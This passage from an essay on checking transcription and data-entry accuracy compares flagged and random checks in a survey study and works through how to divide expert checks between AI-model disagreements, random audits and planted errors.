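In Humphries's test, a word the models disagreed on was about 80 times as likely to be wrong as one they agreed on, so disagreement was a very good guide to what to check.

Other kinds of targeting are less reliable. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008) compared targeted and random checks on a Greek survey of 6,446 people. One person typed in all the data. Software flagged unlikely values, such as a height under 140 cm, and staff compared the flagged entries with the paper forms. They also checked forms chosen at random.

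| Field | Errors among flagged entries | Errors among random entries |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 of 416 (2.6%) | 1 of 800 (0.1%) |
| Number of children | 12 of 223 (5.4%) | 9 of 800 (1.1%) |
| Age at marriage | 5 of 336 (1.5%) | 15 of 424 (3.5%) |

Flagging worked for age and number of children, but not for age at marriage. Many people had married at an unusual age, while most typing errors presumably produced ordinary ages. The difference for age at marriage could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the flags helped.

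The random checks also help estimate how many errors the flags missed. Nine of the 800 randomly checked entries for number of children were wrong, which suggests about 70 such errors in the whole survey, of which the flags caught 12. The estimate is rough because it rests on nine errors, but even if the true total were half as large, the flags would have missed most of them. Mauri and colleagues conclude that electronic checks work better than random ones, and for two of the three fields they did find more errors per check. But the random checks were needed to estimate how many errors the electronic ones missed.

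Both kinds of check found more errors near the end of the form, which had over 100 fields. In the first random check, the error rate was 0.55% for two early fields and 3.64% for two late ones. A project with a result like this could direct its next checks to the late fields. It should not expect the checks alone to improve the typing, because the study's only typist discussed the confirmed mistakes after each of the four phases and did not become more accurate. A study of one typist is weak evidence about anyone else.

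### Dividing a thousand checks

Suppose an archive has 50,000 words of AI transcription with the same error rates as Humphries's documents, and an expert has time for 1,000 checks. Comparing the models produces about 1,860 flags, so the expert cannot check them all.

| Use of the expert's time | Errors found per 100 checks | What else the archive learns |
|---|---|---|
| Words on which the three models disagree | 28 | Which model is usually right |
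| Extra words flagged by adding a fourth model | 3 or 4 | Whether the fourth model is worth its cost |
| Agreed words chosen at random | 0.3 | How many errors the comparison misses |
| Agreed names, dates and numbers | Unknown | Whether the most harmful errors are getting through |
| Planted errors | None | How many errors the expert misses |

If the expert spends all 1,000 checks on disagreements, they will correct about 283 errors. If they spend 700 on disagreements and 300 on an audit of random agreed words, they will correct about 199, which is about 84 fewer.

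That is a lot of work for a small project, especially if the models have already done well on similar documents. But if the archive's handwriting is harder and 2% of the agreed words are wrong, there are more than 900 hidden errors, and correcting the flagged words will barely improve the transcription as a whole. The archive would do better to find another model or have people key the worst pages. It can only find this out through random checks.

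A large project has much less reason to hesitate over random checks, because the number of disagreements grows with the collection, while the number of random checks needed to show a given limit on the error rate does not. For 50 million words, a 3,000-word audit would take less than 0.2% of the time needed to check every disagreement. It is therefore better to decide first how low an error rate the archive needs to demonstrate, set aside enough random checks for that, and allocate the remaining checks according to how much good they are likely to do.

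Whether to spend an expert check on a high-stakes item depends on both the chance of an error and the harm it would do. A flagged word has a 28% chance of being wrong. If 2% of agreed surnames are wrong, checking one is as useful as checking a flagged word only if a wrong surname does 14 times as much harm. In an index, that may well be true if the flagged word is a page number, but probably not if it is another surname. The archive can estimate the surname error rate by auditing a separate random sample of agreed surnames. To estimate the error rate for the whole collection, it then has to weight each type of field by its share of the total, because surnames are over-represented in the audit.

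A few planted errors are enough to give a rough measure of the expert's accuracy. If the expert catches 40 out of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The archive should mix the planted errors, random checks and disagreements together, so the expert can't tell which words the models agreed on and check those less carefully.

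Extra passes over the whole text eventually stop helping. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* describes an experiment in which volunteers who turn scanned books into e-books proofread some books up to ten times. On one book, the tenth pass found no scanning errors, and nearly half of the new notes were about other notes. The proofreaders kept making changes, often to hyphens and ellipses, and across the experiment the rate of changes levelled off at about one word in 2,330.

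A Distributed Proofreaders volunteer also tried to work out when checking is no longer worth the time, and estimated that each error found after publication takes people about 47 minutes to deal with, including writing a complaint, answering it and posting a corrected file. A proofreader can read about 7,050 words of print in that time, so by that estimate the project should aim for no more than one error in 7,050 words. Old handwriting takes much longer to check, and an archive that never corrects its published index spends no time on corrections, although its users still lose time to failed searches. The estimate also treats all volunteers' time as equally valuable, but the project has far fewer people qualified for its later rounds than for its first. An hour of their time is worth more than an hour of a beginner's, because another book has to wait while they spend it.
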